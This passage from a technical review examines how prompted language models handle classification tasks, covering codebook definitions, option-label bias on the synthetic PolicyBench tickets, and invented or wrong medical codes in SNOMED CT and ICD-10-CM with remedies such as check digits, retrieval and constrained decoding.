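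This is good evidence that current models respond to written definitions, at least for protests, but weaker evidence that they apply the definitions correctly, because Mamaev and colleagues did not compare the answers with gold labels. They also chose many borderline texts, which probably made the definitions matter more than they would in an ordinary sample. Switching between definitions of hate speech changed only 3 to 5% of the labels, and the models counted at most 3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition.

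Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, measured how accurately prompted models assigned the Manifesto Project's 56 main codes to 30,000 manifesto statements. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the exact code for 48%, GPT-5.6 Sol for 44%, Qwen3.8 Max for 41% and Mistral Medium 3.5 for 31%. ManifestoBERTa, an encoder that the Manifesto Project had fine-tuned on its own labels, reached 52% on a different sample. Four cheaper models each scored almost the same on both samples, which suggests that the samples are about equally hard. If so, the best prompted model is only about 4 percentage points behind the trained one.

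More capable models did not do better on every code. The stronger GPT, Gemini and Qwen models put 60 to 64% of the statements that annotators had coded "Anti-Growth Economy: Positive" under "Environmental Protection", while the cheaper models from the same companies put 38 to 51% there. Like Claude Sonnet on the Reddit comments about misinformation, the stronger models may have applied the more natural reading of the text instead of the annotators' convention.

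### What a model already takes "toxic" to mean

A model applies its own understanding of a concept, which researchers call an internalised prior. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied this with nine models from 2023 to early 2025 and datasets of toxic or hateful messages. Some of the datasets define their target as only attacks on people because of their race, religion or similar traits, while a gaming dataset counts disruptive behaviour in general.

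Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. They then used encoders to turn this explanation and each dataset's definition into numbers, and measured how similar the two were. They call the average similarity across six encoders "definition-specific familiarity". Calculating it requires no labelled examples, so a researcher could use it to choose a model before annotating anything.

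Across 54 pairs of a model and a dataset, familiarity had a correlation of 0.41 with zero-shot accuracy after adjusting for average differences between datasets, so it accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation. Models that could reproduce more of a dataset's texts, a sign that the texts were in their training data, were not more accurate. But the correlation doesn't establish that familiarity itself helps, because the calculation did not adjust for average differences between models. Better models may both write more precise definitions and classify more accurately.

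In this study, the zero-shot prompt gave only the name of the concept. Adding the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy from about 80% to 82%. Casanova and colleagues also calculated a rescue rate, the share of a model's initial errors that it corrected when the prompt contained more information:

$$\text{rescue rate} = P(\text{correct with the longer prompt} \mid \text{wrong with the zero-shot prompt}).$$

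The correction rate was 34.8% overall and 20.8% for errors the model had made with a stated confidence above 90%. Because the questions had only two possible answers, answering again at random would have corrected half of the model's errors and made half of its correct answers wrong. Three successive prompts, which added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, corrected only 18.7%.

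The models responded to definitions, including wrong ones. When the researchers supplied a definition from another dataset, the share of messages the models flagged fell by 7 to 12 percentage points with narrow definitions and rose by 9 to 13 with broad ones. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it could not be used to detect a wrong definition. One borrowed definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions (82.6% against 82.0%). That could mean that it was closer to how the models already understood the term, or that the annotators had not followed their written definitions very closely.

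### Would a complete codebook be enough?

One reply is that a capable reader with a complete codebook should need no labelled examples, and that the failures come from weak models or poor documentation. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith suggest two standards for a complete codebook. It should settle every question that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts who work independently from the codebook alone should agree almost perfectly. If a codebook meets the second standard, the reply is almost true by definition, because the codebook must contain what a reader needs to reach the gold labels.

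The experiments support part of this reply. Newer models change their answers when the definition changes, and even older models often did better with definitions. Mishra and colleagues found that on the Pakistani texts, giving Llama-3.3-70B the codebook instead of label names alone raised its weighted F1 from 0.59 to 0.70, but on US protests the codebook made little difference.

Small models also don't make full use of a codebook. In the political event scheme that He and colleagues used, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat, staging it counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding. The designers of an older system had turned the codebook's rules into written hypotheses and a decision tree. That system reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 without training on labelled examples, compared with 0.63 for the four small models with the rules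 in the prompt.

Putting the rules in the prompt does not ensure that a model applies them consistently. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook, 21% of the answers changed, although accuracy stayed almost the same. Li and Fang found a similar result with GPT-5.4-nano, which changed 24% of its answers when they reversed the codes within each policy area. Their prompt contained only the codes' titles, some decision rules and eight short examples, so their scores don't show what a 2026 model could do with the Manifesto Project's full handbook, though they saw no improvement when they attached it in pilot runs.

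The larger problem for the reply is that many real codebooks are incomplete. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses a codebook for identifying when politicians claim credit. Independent coders using the published version reached an alpha of only about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Li and Fang calculate that human coders matched the Manifesto Project's master coding 47% and 60% of the time on older test excerpts from British and New Zealand manifestos. Those excerpts differ from Li and Fang's own sample, but the figures suggest that ManifestoBERTa's 52% may not be far from what an individual coder achieves.

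When a codebook leaves a question open, past labels can show how the coders answered it. Mishra and colleagues added the 20 most similar labelled examples to Mistral-7B's prompt for each Pakistani text, and the model's weighted F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77. A program that ignored the codebook and chose the most common label among those 20 examples achieved 93% of that gain without using a language model to classify the text.

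## Routing rules that conflict with the names of the options

In October 2026, Azizi and colleagues tested whether a model answers from the name of an option or from the definition attached to it. They avoided inconsistent human coders by using rules whose correct answers a program can compute. They call a preference for the name option-label bias, which is separate from a tendency to favour one option whatever the text says. Mishra and colleagues saw the same preference for names in political codebooks.

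### One ticket under three pairs of names

Azizi and colleagues built PolicyBench, a test made of customer-support tickets that a program generates from templates by varying six attributes. Each of seven rules determines which tickets to escalate. Some rules have a single condition, while others join conditions with "and" or "or", or negate one. The program computes the correct answer from the ticket's attributes, so annotator error cannot explain a model's wrong answer. Half the tickets meet the rule, so guessing scores 0.50.

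The rule appears only in the definition of one option, and the other option's definition states the opposite. One rule in the paper covers customers who are on the Enterprise plan and ask for money back. Suppose such a customer writes (the ticket is invented): "We're on the Enterprise plan and paid for ten seats we never used. Could you refund them? No hurry." Both conditions hold, so the correct option is the one that carries the rule, whatever its name:

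| Names | Option with the rule | Option with its opposite | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | escalate | hold | escalate |
| Arbitrary | B | A | B |
| Misleading | hold | escalate | hold |

A developer would normally choose the aligned names. Even these could mislead a model here, because a polite request with no deadline doesn't sound like something to escalate. The letters don't suggest any particular action. Under the misleading names, the correct answer is "hold", which looks wrong until one checks how "hold" is defined here.

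Azizi and colleagues tested three versions of Laya, an open decision model with 322 to 421 million weights, and VON, a separate open decision model of similar size. They also ran ordinary language models through label scoring. These are the accuracies on PolicyBench:

| Model | Aligned | Arbitrary (A and B) | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-TD | 0.742 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| Laya-EN | 0.791 | 0.869 | 0.530 |
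| Laya-ML | 0.635 | 0.631 | 0.673 |
| VON | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.909 | 0.835 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.723 | 0.877 | 0.867 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.638 | 0.514 | 0.500 |

Replacing the option names "escalate" and "hold" with letters raised Laya-TD's accuracy by 15 points, even though the original names didn't contradict anything in the request. Digits raised it by 13 points, and the words "alpha" and "beta" by 11. Laya-ML and Llama-3.1-8B did not benefit, but neither was good at the task to begin with, and Llama chose the same option for almost every ticket once the options were letters.

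The familiar names apparently bias Laya-TD towards one answer regardless of the ticket. When the options were called "escalate" and "hold", 63% of its answers matched the one it gave for a blank ticket, compared with 52% when the options were letters. A perfect model would be at about 50%, since each option is correct half the time. Azizi and colleagues think the direction of the bias depends on the rule. The effect of the names also differs between models. Misleading names lowered Laya-EN's score by 26 points, but Laya-TD scored higher with misleading names than with aligned ones.

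The 15-point figure also depends on how the second option is worded. The first version of PolicyBench defined that option as "none of the above applies". In that version, switching to letters raised accuracy by 29 points for Laya-EN and by less than one for Qwen2.5-7B. The models tended to prefer the option with the more specific definition. Swapping the two letters changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 15 points in the first version, but by only 3 after Azizi and colleagues wrote out the opposite of each rule in full.

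### When the name already gives the answer

On most classification tasks, the name of an option is a good guide to its meaning. Azizi and colleagues ran the same comparison on 833 texts from three public datasets, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Laya-TD scored 0.849 with names and definitions, and 0.856 with names alone. The definitions helped when letters replaced the names, raising accuracy from 0.569 to 0.797, but they added nothing when the names were informative.

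That is harmless if "positive" means what it usually means. But when Azizi and colleagues attached each name to another class's definition, Laya-TD's accuracy fell to 0.136. They accept that a reader could see such a request as contradicting itself and having no correct answer, and they rest their argument mainly on the comparison between aligned names and letters, where no request contradicts itself.

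### Decision head or prompt

A month earlier, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar effect in Jev in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*. They gave it 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invoices, security alerts, customer-service conversations and the activity logs of AI agents, then swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no". A model that relied on the definitions would return the other name after the swap. Jev kept the same name on 32.5% of the questions, which reversed its decision, and its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes) fell from 71.3% to 51.6%. When the names were 0 and 1, the swap changed only 2.1% of decisions, and repeating a request changed up to 1.3%. For Laya, swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" changed 76.9% of decisions.

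An early title of this paper attributed the effect to a "constrained decision head", the part of a decision model that scores the options. Azizi and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which have no such head, and no effect in VON, which has one. On one request, VON's probabilities were identical to six decimal places under five sets of names. The difference comes from a single expression in the code. Laya writes each option into the model's input as its name, a colon and its definition. VON writes only the definition and uses the name afterwards to report the answer.

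Azizi and colleagues then changed that expression in both systems, leaving the weights, the decision head and the calibration as they were, so any change in the results came from how the program wrote the request. With names removed from the input, each of the three Laya models scored the same whether the names were aligned, arbitrary or misleading. Adding names to VON's input reduced its accuracy under misleading names from 0.851 to 0.228 on the ordinary classification tasks.

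The result of the Laya half of this experiment was almost inevitable, since requests that differ only in their option names become identical once the names are removed. The VON half is stronger evidence because the model followed the names over the definitions, even though it normally receives no names and nothing forced that result.

Names in the input sometimes help. Adding them to VON raised its accuracy on PolicyBench from 0.852 to 0.875 with the aligned names and to 0.908 with letters. Removing them from Laya-TD lowered its accuracy on the ordinary tasks from 0.849 to 0.807, because the model lost useful information.

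Training also matters, as *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) found by swapping "yes" and "no" for seven open decision models. Kev-9B, decider-2b and Laya all write the name, a colon and the definition into the input, but the swap changed 91% of Laya's answers and only 4% to 7% of the other two models' answers. So including the name in the input can lead to option-label bias, but doesn't always.

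Khan, P and Shaik (2026) show in *Deneb-Vritra* that training can reduce a model's tendency to choose an option by its name. They moved each name to another option's definition in 951 synthetic questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, Laya still chose the option with the familiar name 59% of the time. When the training data also included examples with names moved to the wrong definitions, that share fell to 11%, with no loss of accuracy under the original names. Training only on examples that used letters and random strings as names barely helped.

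Khan and colleagues also traced the effect inside the network. Laya scores an option at a marker, and in four of its 28 layers the marker takes in information from the tokens of the option's name. Blocking that connection in the ordinary fine-tuned model cut name-following from 67% to 16% on a sample of 320 questions. In the models trained with moved names, blocking the connection to the definitions instead raised name-following back to 56–58%. Their training apparently gave the definition more weight without removing the name's influence.

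### A two-call test and four remedies

A user can check for option-label bias by asking the same question twice, changing only the names of the options, and comparing the probabilities. This needs no gold labels or access to the weights. If the probabilities differ, the names are affecting the decision. With a hosted model such as Jev, whose answers vary slightly between identical requests, repeating the original request also shows how much variation to expect. Identical answers do not prove that the model is competent, because a model that always chooses the same definition would pass.

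They also don't prove that the model uses the rest of the request. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, and all four decision models returned almost the same probabilities as before, so VON's accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.263.

The models' stated confidence can't replace the test. Azizi and colleagues measured it by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the ordinary tasks, Laya-TD's AUROC was 0.81 with aligned names and 0.24 with misleading ones, so with misleading names its wrong answers tended to be more confident than its correct ones. We would expect this if the model follows the names, because a clearly positive review then produces a confident error, and the few correct answers come from texts the model was unsure about. A system that accepts confident answers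 and sends the others to a stronger model would therefore keep many of the errors. However, these figures don't measure how well confidence works with PolicyBench's aligned names, which are the more common case.

Azizi and colleagues measured four remedies. The most effective was to name the options A and B and put the whole rule in the definitions, which raised Laya-TD's score on PolicyBench by 15 points. The same change lowered its score on the ordinary tasks by 5 points, because the original names had been helping there.

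The second remedy sends the question once with an empty ticket and divides the resulting probabilities out of every later answer:

$$\tilde{p}_i \propto \frac{p(o_i \mid \text{ticket})}{p(o_i \mid \text{empty ticket})}.$$

Suppose a model gives "escalate" 0.7 and "hold" 0.3 for an empty ticket, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real one. Dividing the real ticket's values by the empty ticket's gives 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes to "hold". With aligned names, this correction raised Laya-TD by 4 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 7, but lowered Laya-EN by 7. It reduced VON to exactly 0.500, the score of a model that always gives the same answer. VON had no bias towards particular names to correct. An empty ticket is also informative under these rules, because a blank message does not come from an Enterprise customer asking for a refund.

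Adding a sentence that told the model to ignore the names gained only 1.4 points. The last remedy is to classify each ticket twice, once with the aligned names and once with the letters, and set aside the tickets whose answers differ. For Laya-TD, this removed 19% of the tickets, 90% of them errors, and left an accuracy of 0.892 on the rest. Using the letters alone gave 0.893 on all the tickets, so running both is worthwhile only when the names have to keep their meaning.

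### Jev and larger models

These experiments cover open models with at most 8 billion weights, and PolicyBench's tickets are synthetic. Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev or any of the strongest commercial language models. Rafe and Das tested Jev and some larger open models, using yes-or-no questions from the same collection as Sun and colleagues. Swapping the names changed 50.5% of Jev's answers and between 40% and 49% of those from Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. Jev's higher figure may partly reflect questions whose definitions began with "yes" or "no", which Sun and colleagues had left out. The swap changed only 17% of Gemma-4-31B's answers, so size alone does not explain the differences.

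There is less evidence on commercial chat models. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 incorrect definitions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and it declined to answer. Three small open models answered anyway. GPT-4 is now far from the state of the art, so the result can't settle what current commercial models would do. Claude Sonnet 5 did respond to different definitions of protest, but none of those definitions openly conflicted with the name.

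With ordinary requests, Jev seems much less sensitive to names than the exchanges suggest. Rafe and Das report that it scored 0.736 on the full collection with the original names and 0.732 with neutral ones. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) replaced readable names with identifiers on other tasks while keeping the definitions, and Jev lost 1.1 points in one planned test and 2.3 in another. Definitions mattered most when the names explained little, adding 25 points on a catalogue of invented software tools with names such as "Mossgate Queue" and about nothing where the names were already clear.

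When the task was to decide whether a post was hateful under real policies, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that readable policy names lowered the accuracy of one Jev set-up by 5 points compared with opaque identifiers. But Sun and colleagues found that labelling the options with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8% on questions with three to sixteen options, although the definitions were unchanged.

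Removing the influence of names does not close the gap with trained classifiers. Rafe and Das used neutral option names in their main comparison, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder still scored 0.793 on the collection where Jev scored 0.732. The gold labels there were another language model's answers, so the encoder could learn that model's labelling patterns.

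## Medical codes and invented identifiers

The decision models in the last section could return only the options in the request. Medical coding has far more options than a request can comfortably hold. ICD-10-CM, the American edition of the international list of diseases, has about 72,000 billable codes. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for recording findings and procedures in patients' notes, has several hundred thousand concepts. A user can leave out the list and ask a language model to write the code, but the model may then write one that doesn't exist.

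### Two ways to get a code wrong

Blood results in American hospital notes often include an entry such as "AnGap-12", meaning an anion gap of 12. SNOMED CT's number for measuring an anion gap is 25469001. If a model writes 25469002, the label is invalid, because no concept has that number. If it writes 70901006, the label is valid but wrong, because that is the number for measuring creatinine. A program can detect the invented number by looking it up, but only someone who reads the note can tell that the creatinine label is wrong.

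A decoder writes a code token by token, so it can combine plausible pieces into a number that nobody has assigned. SNOMED International's *SCTID representation* explains that a concept's meaning cannot be inferred from its number. A model must therefore have memorised which number belongs to which concept. A trained classifier with a fixed output list cannot invent a code, though it can misjudge the note and its list can be out of date.

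The problem became widely known in 2024 through *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, in which Soroush and colleagues asked several models for billing codes. GPT-4 did best. According to Kwan (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Good Medical Coders, If Provided with Tools*, it produced the exact code for 45.9% of items from ICD-9-CM, 33.9% from the newer ICD-10-CM and 49.8% from CPT, the American list of medical procedures. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, mixed fake ICD codes with real ones, for example by altering the last digit, and asked eight models to name only the real ones. GPT-4 ignored 36% of the fakes, and the other seven models ignored none.

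### Working out a check digit

SNOMED CT numbers have a built-in test for such errors. The last digit is a check digit computed from the others. SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* describes the method, which the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969.

Take the anion gap number without its last digit, 2546900. The program goes through it from right to left. It replaces each digit with another, using a table that depends on the digit's position, and combines the replacement $b$ with a running value $a$ that starts at 0:

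$$a * b = \begin{cases} (a+b) \bmod 5 & \text{if } a<5,\ b<5\\ 5 + \big((a+b) \bmod 5\big) & \text{if } a<5,\ b\ge 5\\ 5 + \big((a-b) \bmod 5\big) & \text{if } a\ge 5,\ b<5\\ (a-b) \bmod 5 & \text{if } a\ge 5,\ b\ge 5 \end{cases}$$

| Position from the right | Digit | Replacement | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
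| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

At position 3, for instance, the running value is 6 and the replacement is 7, which gives (6 − 7) mod 5 = 4. Position 0 is reserved for the check digit, which must combine with the final value to give 0. Since (1 + 4) mod 5 = 0, the check digit is 1 and the full number is 25469001.

A typist who gets one digit wrong or swaps two adjacent digits that differ always produces a number that fails this test. A string of random digits passes it one time in ten. To write a valid number reliably, a language model would have to memorise it or carry out the calculation.

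### Three frontier models and 68 discharge notes

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, counted how often recent models fail to do so. They asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have newer successors, to link phrases in 68 hospital discharge notes to SNOMED CT. Each model worked in four settings. In the hardest, it had to find the phrases, give their exact character positions and write the numbers. In another it identified each phrase by its wording and by which occurrence it was, such as the third "hypertension", which spared it from counting characters. In a third setting the researchers marked the phrases in advance. The last one added a search for candidate concepts. These are the shares of invalid identifiers:

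| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find phrases and character positions | 18.7% | 41.6% | 54.5% |
| Find phrases only | 27.7% | 24.8% | 34.1% |
| Phrases already marked | 36.9% | 34.1% | 51.5% |
| Find phrases, choose from retrieved candidates | 0% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

In this table, "invalid" means that the number breaks SNOMED CT's format, so it could never belong to a concept. In most settings, more than 99% of the invented numbers had a wrong check digit.

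The percentages count each distinct identifier once, so they overstate how often a hospital would see an invented one. Suppose a model codes "hypertension" correctly 90 times and then invents ten different identifiers for ten other phrases. Ten of its 100 answers are invented, but counting each identifier once gives ten out of 11. Across all answers, between 11% and 19% of the identifiers did not exist, which is still far too many for unsupervised use.

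Only 1% to 4% of the distinct numbers that did not exist had a valid format. If the models had been writing random digits, about a tenth of the numbers would have passed the check-digit test. The models may often have got a real number almost right, and check digits are good at detecting such errors. Some invented numbers with a correct check digit may also have happened to belong to a real concept, and Born and colleagues would have counted those as real.

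Most of the phrases that led to invented numbers were abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCH, RDW and AnGap. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered these with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. Its code for MCV, 787-2, was correct in LOINC, so the model had interpreted the abbreviation correctly but used the wrong vocabulary. How common a phrase was had almost no effect on whether the model invented a number.

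Marking the phrases in advance left the rate of invented numbers, as a share of all answers, about the same or up to three percentage points higher. The prompt for that setting required a number for every phrase and gave the model no way to decline, whereas a model that looks for phrases itself can skip any it can't match to a number.

The setting with marked phrases does allow a clean separation of the two errors, because every phrase has one gold label and one answer. These shares follow from the accuracies that Born and colleagues report:

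| Model | Correct | Real but wrong | Does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

Real but wrong numbers were two to four times as common as invented ones. Replacing every invented number with the correct one would bring Opus to only 59%.

Some of the real codes that were marked wrong were reasonable answers. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, a company that sells medical coding software, and they used its product to relabel the notes before the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the product's labels as errors. In one note, the original gold label for "AnGap" was 25469001, the number worked out above. After the relabelling it was 271057005, "serum anion gap measurement". A model that answers with the more general concept is now marked wrong, although the prompt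 asked only for the most appropriate one. A check digit cannot detect this kind of label misalignment.

Born and colleagues acknowledge that the relabelling gives Emtelligent's own system an unfair advantage. The better comparison is KIRI, an open dictionary-based system that won the original competition on these notes. Born and colleagues retrained it on 204 other notes with the new labels. They scored all systems by intersection over union (IoU), averaged over concepts. For each concept, IoU is the number of characters that both the system and the gold labels assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. KIRI reached 50.5%. The best prompted model without retrieval reached 9.0% when it had to find the phrases itself and 12.4% when they were marked.

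KIRI and Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial service that Born and colleagues also tested, never invent code numbers. But SNOMED CT had withdrawn 3.5% of the distinct codes that Amazon's service returned, about the same share as for the language models without retrieval. A fixed list prevents withdrawn codes only if someone keeps it up to date.

### Showing a list or searching for candidates

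When the list of labels is short, the prompt can include all of it, as Meher did with the nine types of terrorist attack. This is impractical for ICD-10-CM. If each code and its name took 15 tokens, the 72,000 codes would add more than a million tokens to every request. Even with the full list in the prompt, a model can still write something that isn't on it.

Candidate retrieval shortens the list first, and it suits large label sets outside medicine too. A program uses an encoder to turn the official name of every code into numbers and stores them. When a phrase arrives, the program encodes it in the same way, finds the names with the most similar numbers and puts only those in the prompt. The language model then chooses one. This places a ceiling on the result, because the model cannot choose a code that the search has missed:

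$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{right code retrieved}) \times P(\text{model chooses it} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

If the search finds the right code for 90% of phrases and the model chooses it in 90% of those cases, the system codes 81% of phrases correctly.

Born and colleagues retrieved five candidates per phrase. GPT-5.2 then invented no numbers, and the two Claude models invented one each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop". IoU rose for all three models, from 5–9% to 12–15%, but remained far below KIRI's 50.5%. The search compared each phrase, without the surrounding note, to the concepts' full official names. It probably missed many abbreviations, since "MCH", for example, doesn't look much like the full name of the blood measurement it stands for.

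Their F1 scores moved the other way, with Opus falling from 61.2% to 22.6%, but this may not mean that retrieval did serious harm, because the F1 scores without retrieval are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 72% when it looked for phrases itself, yet it gave the right number for only 30% of the marked phrases. It may have picked easier phrases, or the score may mainly reward finding a phrase. IoU is the safer guide because it comes from the same official scoring program in every setting.

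Many of the remaining errors were close in meaning to the gold label. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for similar concepts, the score for Opus with retrieval rose from 14.6% to 45.4% and KIRI's rose from 50.5% to 63.9%, roughly halving the gap between them.

Retrieval has worked better on easier material. Kwan used a search to give GPT-3.5 Turbo 15 candidates for each of 100 diagnoses. The model chose the right ICD-10-CM code every time, compared with 6 times out of 100 without the search. However, the diagnoses read like the official descriptions in the index ("Open bite of unspecified thumb with damage to nail, sequela"), so the search only had to find nearly identical text.

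de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, used wording from real users. They took 437 Brazilian Portuguese queries from a search engine for ICPC-2, a classification for primary care with about 1,300 categories. The search covered 73,563 expressions, including colloquial terms and acronyms, and returned between 10 and 200 results. Each of 33 models then had to choose a code or leave the answer empty. At its best list length, 28 of the 33 scored an F1 above 0.8. Invalid codes almost disappeared in most models, but models with fewer than 3 billion weights still had trouble with the format.

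The score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Taking the first search result every time, with no language model, scored 0.804. De Almeida and colleagues also counted a missed code only if the model gave no answer at all, so a system that always answers has perfect recall. With precision $p$, its score is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

An F1 of 0.804 corresponds to a precision of 0.67, or 294 correct answers out of 437. GPT-4.5, the best model, had an F1 of 0.874 with 100 search results, and 81% of the codes it gave were correct. Excluding the queries for which the search had found no relevant code raised this only to 84%, so most of its mistakes came from choosing the wrong code from the search results.

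The models also tended to give an answer even when no search result fitted. In other cases, two results fitted. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the search returned codes for both drug use as a risk factor and drug abuse. The annotators had accepted only one, and de Almeida and colleagues consider this a mistake in the gold labels.

### Blocking tokens that lead outside the list

With retrieval, the model can still write any text, so the two Claude models could still invent a number. Constrained decoding limits the output to permitted codes. A program stores these codes as a tree that branches wherever two codes differ. After each token, it looks up which tokens continue towards a permitted code, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

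Suppose the permitted codes are M25.561 (pain in the right knee), M25.562 (pain in the left knee) and R26.2 (difficulty walking). A model coding a note about a painful left knee has written "M25.56". For the next token, it gives a probability of 0.50 to "0", 0.30 to "2", 0.15 to "1" and 0.05 to everything else (these numbers are invented). Without any restriction, it would probably write M25.560, which is not on the list. A program that restricts the model to the list removes "0" and the other forbidden tokens, then divides the remaining two probabilities by their sum, 0.45. This raises "2" to 0.67 and "1" to 0.33, so the model will most likely choose the code for the left knee.

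Constrained decoding, which limits the model to a list of existing codes, always produces a valid code, but it may be the wrong one. In ICD-10-CM, neighbouring codes usually have related meanings, so the forced choice is often close to the right code. SNOMED CT's numbers carry no meaning, so a model that gets only part of a number right could be forced to the number of an unrelated concept. An invented number would at least have been a sign that the model lacked the answer. Constrained decoding removes that sign unless the list includes an option such as "none of these".

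It is therefore safer to let the model work with names and have a program look up the code. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to tell the correct ICD-10-CM code from the codes most closely related to it. The model was right 88.3% of the time when the options showed only descriptions, and 82.5% when they showed only codes.

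Software can also force a model to reply in a fixed format, such as a list with a field called "code". This guarantees that a program can read the reply, but the field can still contain an invented code.

### Errors with valid codes

Coding a whole outpatient visit is harder than coding a phrase, because the model must also decide which conditions deserve a code. Yuan and colleagues had experts label 207 outpatient notes with ICD-10-CM codes, two experts to a note, and kept 120 of them for testing. They gave 12 language models a short prompt that contained neither a list of codes nor any coding rules. Besides exact matches, they counted partial matches, in which the predicted code agrees with the gold label one or two levels higher in the classification. If the gold label is I11.9, hypertensive heart disease without heart failure, then I11.0, the same disease with heart failure, is wrong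 as an exact match but right one level up. These are F1 scores in percent for some of the systems:

| System | Exact match | One level up | Two levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 43.0 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| Mistral Large | 35.8 | 42.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 35.3 | 42.8 | 45.4 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 35.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12.3 | 14.1 | 15.5 |

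Most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortfall comes from codes that are unnecessary, absent or in the wrong part of the classification, rather than from the near misses that Yuan and colleagues emphasise. Giving credit for near misses adds 11 points to its score, but even the most generous matching leaves it 46 points short.

PLM-ICD, a classifier built on an encoder, scored below 10 of the 12 prompted models. It was designed for inpatient records and had not been trained on labelled examples of this task. Yuan and colleagues attribute its low score to the outpatient notes, which are shorter and more fragmented. The result shows that a trained classifier may keep little of its advantage on a different kind of note. PLM-ICD gained more from partial matching than any prompted model, which suggests that it often recognised the kind of illness without finding the exact code.

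Several of the prompted models' typical mistakes involved valid codes. One model coded a patient's difficulty walking as well as the displaced spinal disc that caused it, but under the coding rules a symptom doesn't get its own code when a diagnosis explains it. Models also coded suspected conditions, although outpatient coders should record only confirmed ones. Both answers break annotation conventions, though a doctor would find nothing medically wrong with them. Calling a clash with the Rangers a riot breaks the rules of the Pakistani codebook in the same way.

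Writing the rules into the prompt helped a capable model. Detailed instructions raised the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 39.8 to 47.9, and adding a request to reason step by step raised the score to 55.6. The same combination lowered the weaker Claude 3 Haiku's score from 41.6 to 27.2. Haiku improved more from examples. Fine-tuning on 67 labelled notes raised its score from 40.6 to 56.9, but only when it was trained to write each code with its description. When Yuan and colleagues trained it to write codes alone, its score fell to zero.

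A second stage then replaced each predicted code with the best match among its relatives in the official classification. In one note about a painful left knee, this changed the code from the right knee to the left. Haiku without fine-tuning improved from 41.6 to 47.2, but the fine-tuned Haiku gained less than a point and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing. All the candidates in this stage were real codes, but the best result was still only 57.6.

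### Fine-tuning on synthetic notes

Another fine-tuning experiment produced a much larger gain. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) raised the exact-match F1 of Llama 3 70B from 0.180 to 0.704 on ICD-10-CM and from 0.193 to 0.736 on CPT. They did not use retrieval or try to improve the prompt for the untuned model, so 0.180 is a low starting point.

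The training and test notes were both synthetic. To protect patients' privacy, Cook and colleagues had a language model write notes around chosen diagnoses, following the structure of real documents. To assign the ICD-10-CM labels, they used a search to find candidate codes for each part of a note and a language model to choose among them. The fine-tuned model could therefore score well by learning to reproduce that system's labels, even where a professional coder would choose different codes.

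A smaller test suggests that this happened. Clinical experts reviewed the labels on 100 synthetic notes and rejected those they thought wrong. Against the remaining labels, the fine-tuned model scored an F1 of 0.44. It found 86% of the approved codes, but only 32% of the codes it gave were among them. The test covered only codes for advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances, so its F1 is not directly comparable with the 0.704. Still, the model gave far more codes than the experts would accept, on notes that are probably tidier than real ones.

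### Invalid labels when the list is short or learned

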